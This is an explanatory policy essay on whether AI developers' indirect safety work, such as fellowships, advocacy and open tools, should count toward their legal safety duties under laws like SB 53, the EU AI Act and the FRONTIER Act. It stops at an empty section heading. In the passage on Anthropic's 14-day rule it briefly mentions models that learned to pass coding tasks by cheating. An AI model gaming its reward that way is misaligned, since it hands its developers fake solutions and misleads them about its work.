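# Whether Indirect Safety Work Can Count Toward an AI Developer's Safety Obligations

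## Safety obligations, direct work and indirect work

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and puts them into use. Its safety obligations are what laws, regulators' orders and its own public promises require it to do to prevent those models from causing serious harm. Large developers also pay for work that makes AI safer in general, such as university research, lobbying for new rules and free testing software. Whether any of this work should count towards a developer's obligations for its own models is unsettled.

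Suppose a hypothetical developer must by law spend $300 million a year on safety. It gives a university $30 million for fellowships that train AI safety researchers and asks the regulator to count the gift. If the regulator agrees, the developer owes $270 million of work on its own models. Otherwise it owes the full $300 million, and the fellowships become an additional expense that it might not take on. A similar requirement has been proposed in California. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 state senator Josh Becker put forward a Frontier AI Safety Act, which would make major developers devote a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and submit to independent verification.

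The fellowships are indirect safety work, which lowers AI risk through other people or institutions. Direct safety work lowers the risk from the developer's own systems, for instance by testing, securing, monitoring or fixing them. Giving credit means counting indirect work as partly fulfilling a duty, so that the developer owes less direct work. How workable this is depends first on the kind of duty.

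### Conduct, spending and remedial duties

Most existing AI safety law imposes conduct duties, which are obligations to do a specified thing. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the largest AI models, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety problems to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also lists internal governance systems and whistleblower protections. To enforce duties like these, the regulator checks whether the developer did what was required, such as filing an incident report.

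A spending duty is an obligation to devote a set amount or share of money, staff or computing power to safety. So far these exist mainly as pledges and proposals, several of which appear in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised in 2023 to put 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then into research on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a minimum share of computing power for safety research that outsiders can inspect. The choice of base greatly affects how much a duty requires as a company grows. OpenAI's 20 percent applied to the computing power it had secured by a fixed date, so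 the pledge became a smaller fraction of the company's total with every chip it bought afterwards, whereas a third of the research budget grows with the budget.

Remedial duties arise after a violation, or after an accusation that a company settles. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes a 2026 settlement in which one of the largest social media platforms agreed with 47 US states, Washington, D.C., and US territories to pay up to $17.1 billion and make major changes to protect young users. A company seeking credit for indirect safety work under such a settlement would face quite different obstacles for the payment and for the required changes.

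Credit is easy to write into a spending duty because direct and indirect work share a unit. The developer owes $300 million, the fellowships cost $30 million, and anyone can do the subtraction. (Whether the regulator should allow it is another matter. A dollar measures what went in, and two projects with the same budget can differ enormously in how much risk they remove.)

Now suppose the duty is to test a new model, before release, for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and the developer offers its fellowship grant instead. This duty has no amount from which to subtract the $30 million. It exists because somebody needs to know what this particular model can do, and the grant doesn't provide that knowledge. A regulator could set an exchange rate, say by letting the developer skip a $2 million test in return for a $2 million gift, but that would turn the conduct duty into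 a fee for releasing untested models. Some conduct duties do contain a quantity, such as a number of audits per year, so a rule could at least state the credit as "one audit fewer". But the skipped audit would have provided knowledge about a specific model at a specific time, which no fellowship supplies.

Whether indirect work counts toward a spending duty can also depend on the unit in which the duty is measured. If the duty is measured in computing power, free computing time for outside researchers fits it, but a cash grant to a university does not. The choice of unit has practical consequences. In Gan's model of a single AI lab, every unit of computing power moved into safety research comes out of either customer service or capability research (the work of making models more powerful), and taking it from capability research slows the arrival of more dangerous models. A cash gift slows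 their arrival only to the extent that the developer would otherwise have spent the money on chips for capability research.

It is also hard to define what counts toward a spending duty when only direct work is eligible. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and count computing power but find it harder to tell safety research from capability research, and that genuine safety research can make a model more capable. So a regulator who excludes all fellowships and grants still has to decide which of the developer's in-house projects count toward the $300 million.

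### Telling direct from indirect work

Three questions help to place a given piece of work. Whose system becomes safer? Through whose decisions does that happen? And can anyone check the effect? Applied to four common activities, they give these answers:

| Activity | Whose system becomes safer? | Through whose decisions? | Can anyone check the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming one's own model | The developer's | The developer's | Largely: testers can repeat the attacks after the fix |
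| Releasing the testing tool used for it | Any model whose developer adopts the tool | Other developers' | In part: downloads are countable, avoided harm is not |
| Paying an outside auditor of one's own model | The developer's | The auditor's on what to report, the developer's on what to fix | Largely: the audit leaves a report that others can follow up |
| Funding a fellowship | Unknown in advance | The university's, the fellows' and their later employers' | Papers and jobs are countable, the effect on risk hardly |

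Red-teaming is a systematic search for a system's weak points, often by looking for inputs that make a model misbehave. It is the clearest example of direct work, although finding a flaw does not reduce risk until somebody fixes it. A developer that red-teams thoroughly and then releases the model unchanged has gained little besides information.

Auditing is the direct work that people are most likely to mistake for indirect work, because the developer pays an outsider to do it, as with a grant. It is direct because the auditor examines the developer's own model. The audit is worth having because the auditor is independent, and recent rules and drafts rely on that independence. Illinois in 2026 passed the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A draft federal bill from Anthropic, the developer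 of the Claude models, would let a lab pay its evaluators only if the payment does not affect their independence, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports. Whether work is direct or indirect therefore depends on whose system it makes safer. The answers about decisions and checking show how much a regulator would have to take on trust if it gave credit for the work.

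A regulator would have to take nearly everything about the fellowship on trust. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a programme of this type run by OpenAI. From September 2026 to February 2027, outside researchers receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff, and each is expected to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. A regulator can verify that a paper exists, but whether it makes any model safer depends on who reads it, and the fellow may no longer be working on safety in five years.

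Some work is both direct and indirect. OpenAI's fellows get no access to the company's internal systems, but they get credits to use its models through the public interface. If a fellow finds a fault in a released OpenAI model and OpenAI repairs it, a grant meant for the field has also made the donor's own product safer. The testing tool is direct work that also helps others. Suppose a developer spends $5 million building the tool for its own red team and another $200,000 tidying the code, writing instructions and publishing it. The $5 million is direct work, which the developer needed anyway. Only the $200,000 was spent on helping others, although the benefit to them may be far greater than that. If the developer had already reported the $5 million as spending on its own testing, reporting the whole $5.2 million as a gift to the field would count that $5 million twice.

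One can usually split such projects by asking what the developer would have spent if only its own models mattered. The split will be rough, and the developer knows much more than the regulator about where to make it.

### Field-building, advocacy and public goods

Indirect work comes in three main forms, which overlap.

Field-building means increasing the number, skill or organisation of the people who work on AI safety, through fellowships, grants and courses. A current example is OpenAI's contribution of $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the fund's total at more than £27 million, with typical grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI says that its money does not influence which projects the fund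 selects. In terms of whose decisions matter, this is about as far from direct work as a developer's spending can get. Business Today converts the total to $34 million, so the $30 million fellowship gift in the opening case would nearly equal one of the largest dedicated funds for independent AI safety research.

Advocacy is spending or speaking to change laws, standards or public opinion on AI safety. Anthropic's draft bill is an example. Among other things, it would require developers to test their models and report major incidents. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* cites a company spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had been urging the underlying proposals on federal and state lawmakers since June 2026. The scale of this effort is hard to state in money, because press accounts give no figure and drafting a bill and meeting legislators takes mostly staff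 time. People also disagree about whether a given law would lower risk, a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise with fellowships. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A supporter of those laws might think the lobbying makes AI less safe.

Here, a public good is a safety resource that anyone can use without using it up, such as an open testing tool or published research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, to study the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the researchers publish, every user of such models can benefit. But the company sets the price of its own credits, so $50,000 of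 credits may cost it much less than that, and a spending requirement that counted them at face value could overstate what the company spent.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, has a convenient list of larger sums committed to societal resilience, meaning the ability of societies to absorb, adapt to and recover from shocks and harms.

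| Funder | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion pledged | Causes that include technical solutions to AI resilience |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community innovation, economic opportunity |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million, in grants of up to £200,000 | Safeguarding societal systems |
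| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Research on techniques such as watermarking, and education campaigns about risks |

This list overstates what developers spend on indirect safety work. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor, the foundation's chair, explains that the $25 billion covers curing diseases as well as AI resilience, but he doesn't give the split between them. He forecasts that the foundation will spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience and community programmes combined. The resilience work starts with children and young people, biosecurity and the safety of AI models, which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic research. The share that resembles the subject of an AI safety duty is therefore unknown, and is only part of the resilience spending. The money also comes from a non-profit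 foundation rather than the company that trains the models, so a regulator would have to decide whether the company may claim the foundation's gifts.

The $50 million looks even less like safety work. The amount matches the first round of the People-First AI Fund, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced a second round of the same size in October 2026. That round gives unrestricted grants to 163 non-profits in community services, the arts and local journalism, which are exploring how AI can help them. These may be excellent grants, but they were never meant to stop a model from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's $10 million goes to economics, and the British money comes from a government. The $2 million fund of Microsoft and OpenAI is the closest item on the list to advocacy with a stated dollar amount, because part of it pays for public education about AI risks.

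Bengio and colleagues describe the known spending as small relative to overall AI investment, comparing it with the $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. They also find little concrete evidence on whether resilience measures work in an AI setting, so it is hard to say how much direct work this spending could replace.

### Credit, recognition and dilution

A regulator that values the fellowships can give them recognition instead of credit. Recognition means reporting or rewarding indirect work without reducing any duty. In the opening case, it might be a line in a public register that shows $300 million of direct work and $30 million for fellowships. The developer's reputation benefits, but it still owes the full $300 million. Credit would also reduce the amount it owes, so companies have an obvious reason to prefer it. Much of the dispute is about whether recognition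 alone would lead companies to do enough indirect work.

The drawback of credit is dilution, the fall in direct safety work that results when indirect work counts towards the duty. In the opening case dilution can be as high as $30 million, but the amount depends on what the developer would have done without credit, not just on the legal minimum. A developer that already spends $400 million on testing and securing its own models, because customers and insurers insist on it, may cut nothing when its legal minimum drops to $270 million. One that spends only the legal minimum will probably cut the full $30 million. If that second developer had been planning to fund the fellowships anyway, the credit produces no new fellows, and its own models get $30 million less testing, security and repair.

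## What current AI laws and proposals allow to count

No AI safety law in force in December 2026 appears to give a developer credit for indirect work. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the model-testing non-profit METR, lists no such credit among the duties it sets out from California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. The definitions, framework duties and audit rules of the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan federal bill of July 2026, do not include one either. Nearly all of these duties concern how a developer handles its own models, so a gift to a university does not fulfil them. But several of the texts also have looser provisions that might allow indirect work to count.

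### State laws in the United States

SB 53 covers developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, with stricter rules for those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A developer in the stricter group must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models". It must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of its conclusions about catastrophic risks "resulting from internal use of its frontier models". Each duty concerns the developer's own systems, so the developer that gave $30 million for fellowships would still have to produce all of these documents on the same dates.

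The gift probably wouldn't reduce a fine either. Kodama and Chen note that the penalty can reach $1 million per violation, in an amount "dependent upon the severity of the violation", and donating to universities doesn't make hiding an incident any less severe.

The law lists the topics that a framework must cover, such as risk assessment and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it largely leaves developers to decide how much to promise on each. It then makes those promises binding. Suppose one developer promises 40 tests before every release, and another promises 20 tests and a $30 million fellowship programme. Both comply if they keep their promises, so the second gets something close to credit for its fellowships without asking for it. It could even drop the fellowships later, since the maximum penalty for a broken promise is far below the $30 million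 it would save.

SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. If the University of California hosts the cluster, the university may accept private donations for it. An AI developer could donate, but the donation would not change the developer's duties under the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it is quite similar to the California law, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and write more detailed frameworks. The added detail makes it harder to substitute fellowships for tests, because a regulator can see more exactly what is missing. Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to use third-party auditors. A developer that funded excellent academic research on auditing AI models would still need an auditor for its own models.

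### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's safety duties apply to companies that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have signed the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which describes one way to comply. Meta declined to sign. According to Kodama and Chen's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

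Under Article 55 of the Act, companies outside the Code "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's guidelines expect such a company to explain how its measures ensure compliance, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. One of the Code's measures is that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A company might substitute a different testing arrangement, but a fellowship programme would leave the gap because nobody outside the company would have examined the model.

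The Code doesn't require a signatory to engage an external evaluator for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code's definition. So European rules sometimes let a developer do less direct work, but only on the basis of evidence about the model.

The closest thing to a spending duty is the requirement to give risk management teams appropriate resources. It sets no amount from which a developer could deduct a grant, and money given to a university is hardly a resource for the developer's own risk team.

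In the Code's opening principles, signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, which are public goods, but such sharing is not one of the Code's ten commitments. The commitments go further on outside research, requiring signatories to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. This access costs the developer something and helps outside researchers, but it is still direct work because the researchers are studying the developer's own models.

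Help of this kind might reduce a fine under Article 101 of the Act, which allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and take into account commitments that the company has made under a code of practice. This favours companies that have signed the Code, whose commitments include free access for evaluators. Those commitments do not include general gifts to the field, so a developer that wanted a lower fine because of its fellowships would have to rely on the Act's broad language about proportionality.

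Article 93 may leave more room for counting indirect work. When the Commission has serious concerns about a model, it may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to implement "mitigation measures to address a systemic risk", the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. For example, if the concern is that a model could help people make pathogens, the developer could offer somewhat better filters plus €20 million for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Screening makes misuse less likely to succeed, so it is arguably a mitigation measure. If the Commission accepted the funding in place of still better filters, it would in effect be giving credit for indirect work. However, the developer has no right to such a deal, and fellowships would be much harder to present as mitigation of a specific risk.

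### The White House accord and the federal proposals

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among the accord's provisions. All of these concern how a company runs its own operations. The accord is voluntary, so it creates no enforceable duty that credit for indirect work could reduce. A signatory that neglected its audit and cited its university grants instead would have to justify this to the public, and perhaps to the White House, but not to a court.

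The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an enforceable federal duty for large developers to publish and follow a framework covering each of their frontier models, and to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the bill in *AI #179 Part 2* as essentially a federal version of SB 53 and RAISE, though he says he had not analysed it in detail. Three of its provisions bear on indirect work.

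The first is the standard for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Licensed organisations would assess whether such a developer's risk mitigation is adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". A model's risk depends partly on the world around it. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is less dangerous where DNA suppliers screen their orders and hospitals detect outbreaks early. A developer that had paid for such defences could argue that the assessment should count them. This credit would be odd, because the defences would also lower the measured risk of every competitor's models, including those of companies that paid nothing.

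The bill's spending threshold would slightly favour indirect work over direct work for developers just below it. The threshold counts money "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", so what a developer spends on securing and testing its own models brings it closer to the stricter duties. A company with enough revenue to qualify that has spent $9.8 billion over three years would cross the threshold by spending another $300 million on testing. If it gave that money to universities for fellowships instead, it might well stay below, since it's doubtful that such grants are attributable to any of the listed activities. Few companies will be that close to the threshold, and the sponsors surely didn't intend this effect.

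A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and the organisations that assess the largest developers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. A developer that makes grants to testing non-profits, a natural form of field-building, could therefore disqualify some of the people best able to check its models. The bill's definitions leave open whether a grant is a financial interest, and a later law that gave credit for grants to evaluators would have to settle this.

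Anthropic has proposed two sets of federal rules. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes one from June 2026, which would require developers to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. The other, a draft bill that became public in October, was narrower in at least one respect. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, reports that the bill would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars in damage. As reported, both documents impose conduct duties.

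The override of state rules may be the most important part of the October draft for deciding whether indirect safety work earns credit. If federal law replaces state law, Congress's decision about credit applies everywhere, but if federal law is only a minimum, a state can refuse credit that Congress allows. Anthropic's position on the override seems to have changed. According to Tech Trenches, a company policy lead said two days after the full draft surfaced that Anthropic would update the clause.

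On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came out for a federal minimum. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises as follows:

- Developers assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and publish serious incidents.
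- A government body or licensed third parties test and audit the models, and the authorities can block a model that poses unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators work inside the company with access close to that of employees.
- A much more capable new model may not help to improve the next generation for about 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.
- The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards don't match its capabilities.

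A developer couldn't meet any of these by paying for safety work elsewhere. In the same essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's published safety techniques, hiring and advocacy push other companies to behave better, and he gives this as a reason for the company to exist. But none of his five principles would let a company count such influence towards its duties.

He would also keep existing liability law, and thezvi quotes him as writing, "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." On that view, a developer whose fellowships had satisfied the regulator could still lose a lawsuit for not taking reasonable care with its own model.

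Advocacy of this kind would be awkward to credit. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI calls the essay very good but points out that the one federal bill Anthropic had backed did none of what the essay describes. A regulator that gave credit for advocacy would have to decide whether to count the essay, the October draft or both.

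### Spending duties and pledges

Credit would make the most difference to a duty measured in money, staff or computing power, and none of the laws above sets one. Senator Becker's proposal in California, which would oblige major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, comes closest. If "their research" includes research that they pay universities to do, fellowships count in full from the start, and the question of credit disappears into a definition. (A proposed US tax credit for AI security research is a different thing, since it would lower a company's taxes and leave its safety duties alone.)

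The best-known number, one third, comes from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, first published in October 2023 by researchers led by Yoshua Bengio. The paper describes research problems including honesty, robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, which gives a fair idea of which subjects qualify. It does not specify whether a company could meet its third through grants to outsiders, or how to divide a project that makes a model both safer and more useful.

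However, the call went to public funders as well as large technology companies. A public research council has no frontier models of its own to test or secure, so its entire third would be indirect work. Research by outsiders is therefore evidently a legitimate use of the money under the call. It doesn't follow that a company could spend its whole third that way.

OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent was more specific about its purpose, but holding the company to it still proved very hard. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team meant to lead the work. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 percent and that its leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The company had published no schedule and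 no definition of what would count, so outsiders had little to check beyond what former staff told journalists.

In December 2023 OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superintelligent AI, the subject of the pledge. There is no sign that OpenAI counted the grants towards the 20 percent, which was a promise of computing power. If the pledge had allowed credit for indirect work like this, the company could have reported real progress on it while its own team was short of chips.

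In September 2026 OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10 percent of its computing power had moved to safety. This share is not directly comparable to the 20 percent it pledged in mid-2023, because the pledge was based on its computing power at that time. If OpenAI's total has more than quadrupled since then, which is very likely, even 5 percent of the present total is more than the original pledge. The top of the reported range is twice the bottom, and for a company of OpenAI's size the difference alone would be a very large research budget.

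Anthropic has reported moving dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning (training by reward), pretraining and inference. More than 100 further transfers are under way, according to Mynavi News. Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay freed people for security and monitoring and helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is all direct work, and a spending duty measured in staff would capture it quite well. Taking engineers off pretraining also slows the next AI model, much as taking chips off capability research does in Gan's model.

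The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, starts from that second effect. It proposes to steer developers' resources from the riskiest research to safer activities. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* introduces the institute's work on whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Unlike a minimum safety share, a rule of this kind would depend on where the resources came from. A developer could satisfy it without doing any safety work, by moving chips from self-improvement research to answering customers' questions. Safety fellowships paid for out of the marketing budget would not count, because they would take nothing from the risky research. Whether free computing time for outside safety researchers counted would depend on what the developer had been using those chips for.

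### Anthropic's 14-day rule

A spending duty needs a definition of safety work, so it is useful that Anthropic now has an internal rule that depends on one. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model for research "aimed at furthering the development of upcoming models". The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn, and to give human researchers time to study the new model. The company exempts safety work, and Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

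He wants the law to require a longer wait, with an exemption that seems narrower. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) describes the exceptions he would allow.

| | Anthropic's own rule | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the wait | 14 days | 60 to 90 days, with possible extension |
| Work exempt from it | Alignment, security and other safety work | Narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests |
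| Status | Voluntary trial | Principle without bill text |

The exemption lets Anthropic use the new model for safety research during the two-week wait. It isn't credit, because no amount of safety research shortens the wait. A developer would get credit if, for example, it could cut the wait to ten days by funding fellowships.

The exemption also doesn't distinguish between direct and indirect work, because it depends on the purpose of the research, regardless of who benefits. On a plain reading, it covers both an engineer who uses the new model to find security holes in Anthropic's servers (direct work) and one who uses it to write a free testing tool for other companies (indirect work).

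Work that improves both safety and capability is harder to classify. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic is revising its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, to improve alignment. Suppose an engineer uses a new model on its third day to repair a set of coding tasks that earlier models had learned to pass by cheating. The next model will be more honest, and it will probably also write better code, since it can no longer earn its reward with fake solutions. The rule's main clause forbids the repair because it furthers the development of an upcoming model, but the exemption allows it because it is alignment work.

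For now Anthropic decides such cases itself, and this is Tech Trenches' main complaint. The post says that Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to judge where to draw the line, but doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or logging which jobs used the new model. That criticism seems right, and a log would take fairly little work to keep. METR, which has already spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, would be an obvious choice to review it, though the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in that review.

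Anthropic gains little by calling a doubtful project safety work, because otherwise it would have to wait only two weeks to start. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be four to six times as long, and METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before, with most of the speed-up probably due to the company's own use of AI. A developer that defined safety work generously could then use the best available model up to three months sooner, when competitors are often only months apart.

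## Arguments for crediting indirect work

Under current laws and proposals, a developer that funds fellowships still owes nearly all the same direct work. The four main arguments for changing this are that developers fund too little shared research, that a dollar spent on some indirect work may lower risk more than the last dollar spent on direct work, that the public faces risks from every developer's models, and that somebody has to train the people who do direct work. Few writers have applied these arguments to AI safety duties, so most of the evidence comes from related questions, such as insurance, market competition and the careers of AI safety fellows.

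### Shared research and spillovers

1. Safety research by one developer also helps its rivals, who pay nothing for it.
2. The developer therefore gets only part of the benefit and pays for less research than would be good for everyone.
3. Credit makes this research cheaper for the developer, because each dollar also reduces what it owes.
4. So credit would bring spending on shared research closer to the right level.

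Economists call the benefit that one company's research brings to its rivals a spillover, and spillovers are the usual reason for governments to fund basic research. Trout (2025) applies the idea to AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Safety research consists mostly of ideas, which spread to competitors more easily than machines do, and a developer has to pay much of the cost up front. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doesn't think this affects all safety research equally. Companies have worked hard to refine reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, presumably because it also improves the product. Exploratory work is more likely to be underfunded, such as research on new kinds of AI system with mathematical safety guarantees. Trout infers this shortfall from economic theory and the youth of the field, and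 doesn't try to measure it.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes a similar argument about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Whoever builds a hard benchmark pays for expert time, validation and checks that models haven't already seen the answers. Regulators, business customers and the public then use the results for free. The shortage of hard benchmarks gets worse as models improve, because old tests no longer distinguish strong models and somebody has to pay for new ones.

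*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically models the behavior of profit-seeking companies. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run customer chatbots. An agency loses money if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The provider first decides how much safety training data to pay for, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency can add its own safety data before they all compete for customers.

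The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its data help every agency but it earns money from them only through the fees. With subscription fees and equal bargaining power, it collects half of the benefit, so it invests as if the benefit were half as large. This supports the under-supply argument quite well, since competition encourages firms to make their own products safer, while the shared data they rely on get too little investment.

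However, the same model also contains a serious objection to credit. Each agency's own safety effort is

k\* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

where k_m is the total amount of safety data that the agency would want, n is the amount that the provider supplies, and ρ (between 0 and 1) measures how well the provider's data transfer to the agency's task. Suppose an agency wants 100 units and the provider's data are worth 40 to it. The agency collects the other 60. If the provider raises its contribution to 50, the agency cuts its own to 50, and the chatbot is exactly as safe as before. More work by the provider improves safety only once it is worth more than 100 units and the agencies have stopped collecting data altogether. Until then it just saves them money.

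Tsoy finds that subsidizing the provider raises total safety only when the agencies no longer invest. While they still invest, the subsidy has to go to them. Credit is a kind of subsidy, and the public gives up direct work to provide it. If a developer moves $30 million from testing its own models to research that other companies would have done anyway, its own models become riskier and the other companies' models become no safer.

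Supporters reply that companies can cut back only on work they would otherwise have done. A travel agency would not have developed mathematical safety guarantees, and a small AI developer probably wouldn't have built its own benchmark for bioweapons knowledge. Tsoy's model also covers only everyday failures that more data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. Most of the damage from a catastrophe falls on outsiders, so companies have less reason to spend money on preventing one, and shared research has less spending to displace. This reply seems right for exploratory research, but it leaves little reason to credit incremental improvements to existing methods.

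Even for exploratory research, credit is only one possible remedy, and the following alternatives would not require letting a developer test its own models less. Trout proposes making developers buy catastrophe insurance, ideally from a single insurer that they own together. Such an insurer would have a reason to fund safety research because it would pay fewer claims whichever developer used the results. It wouldn't fund speculative techniques with no bearing on its customers' existing products, so Trout still considers public grants essential. *Position* (2025), a paper on open models, would instead require developers to release, with each frontier model, a small open "analog" on which outsiders could do safety research. The paper estimates that this would take one extra run of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. A levy on developers is another option.

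### Where the next dollar lowers risk most

1. A safety duty exists to lower risk, and spending is only a means to that.
2. Each further dollar of direct work usually lowers risk by less than the one before.
3. Past some point, a dollar of indirect work lowers risk by more.
4. A duty that counts only direct work makes the developer keep spending past that point.
5. So credit would lower risk by more for the same money.

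Suppose the last $30 million a developer spends on direct work removes 1 unit of expected harm, which is the size of the possible damage multiplied by its probability. The developer could instead spend that money building a testing tool and give it away. The tool would remove 0.4 units at each developer that adopts it, including the one that built it.

| Developers using the tool | Harm removed | Compared with $30 million of direct work |
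|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 less |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 less |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.2 more |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 more |

The tool does better with three or more adopters and worse with one or two. The argument therefore depends on adoption, which the company paying for the tool doesn't control. That company can write clear instructions and answer questions, but it can't make a rival run the tool. The rival's engineers may distrust a competitor's code or find that it doesn't suit their models. Its lawyers may prefer not to discover faults that the rival would then have to report.

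This makes credit a gamble, because the developer gives up a fairly certain reduction in risk for one that depends on its competitors. Supporters could reply that a regulator oversees many such projects and can focus on the average. If one tool in four catches on, and each successful tool gets 12 adopters, the average tool removes 0.25 × 12 × 0.4 = 1.2 units, which is more than direct work removes, even though three quarters of the money achieves nothing. But the regulator would need a realistic estimate of adoption, and the developer that wants the credit is a poor source for one. Granting credit only after others have adopted the tool would avoid this problem, but the developer would have to wait.

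Counting adopters can overstate a tool's benefit, because the tool may replace safety work that developers were already doing. Suppose three developers adopt the tool, and one of them retires an in-house test that was removing 0.3 units. The tool then adds only 0.1 units at that company and 0.9 in total, so the direct work would have been better.

Even when total harm falls, some people may face more of it. With three adopters, the developer that paid for the tool gives up 1 unit of direct protection and gets 0.4 back from the tool, so its own models cause 0.6 units more expected harm. The other two developers' models together cause 0.8 units less. Total expected harm falls by 0.2 units, but people affected by the first developer's models are worse off and might reasonably ask why the regulator allowed it.

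It is also unclear whether any developer has reached the point where direct work yields so little. Anthropic probably spends more on safety than most developers, yet it recently fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Many of these may have been trivial, and the number of issues doesn't measure risk, but it suggests that Anthropic still had useful work to do on its own systems.

### Risk from other developers' models

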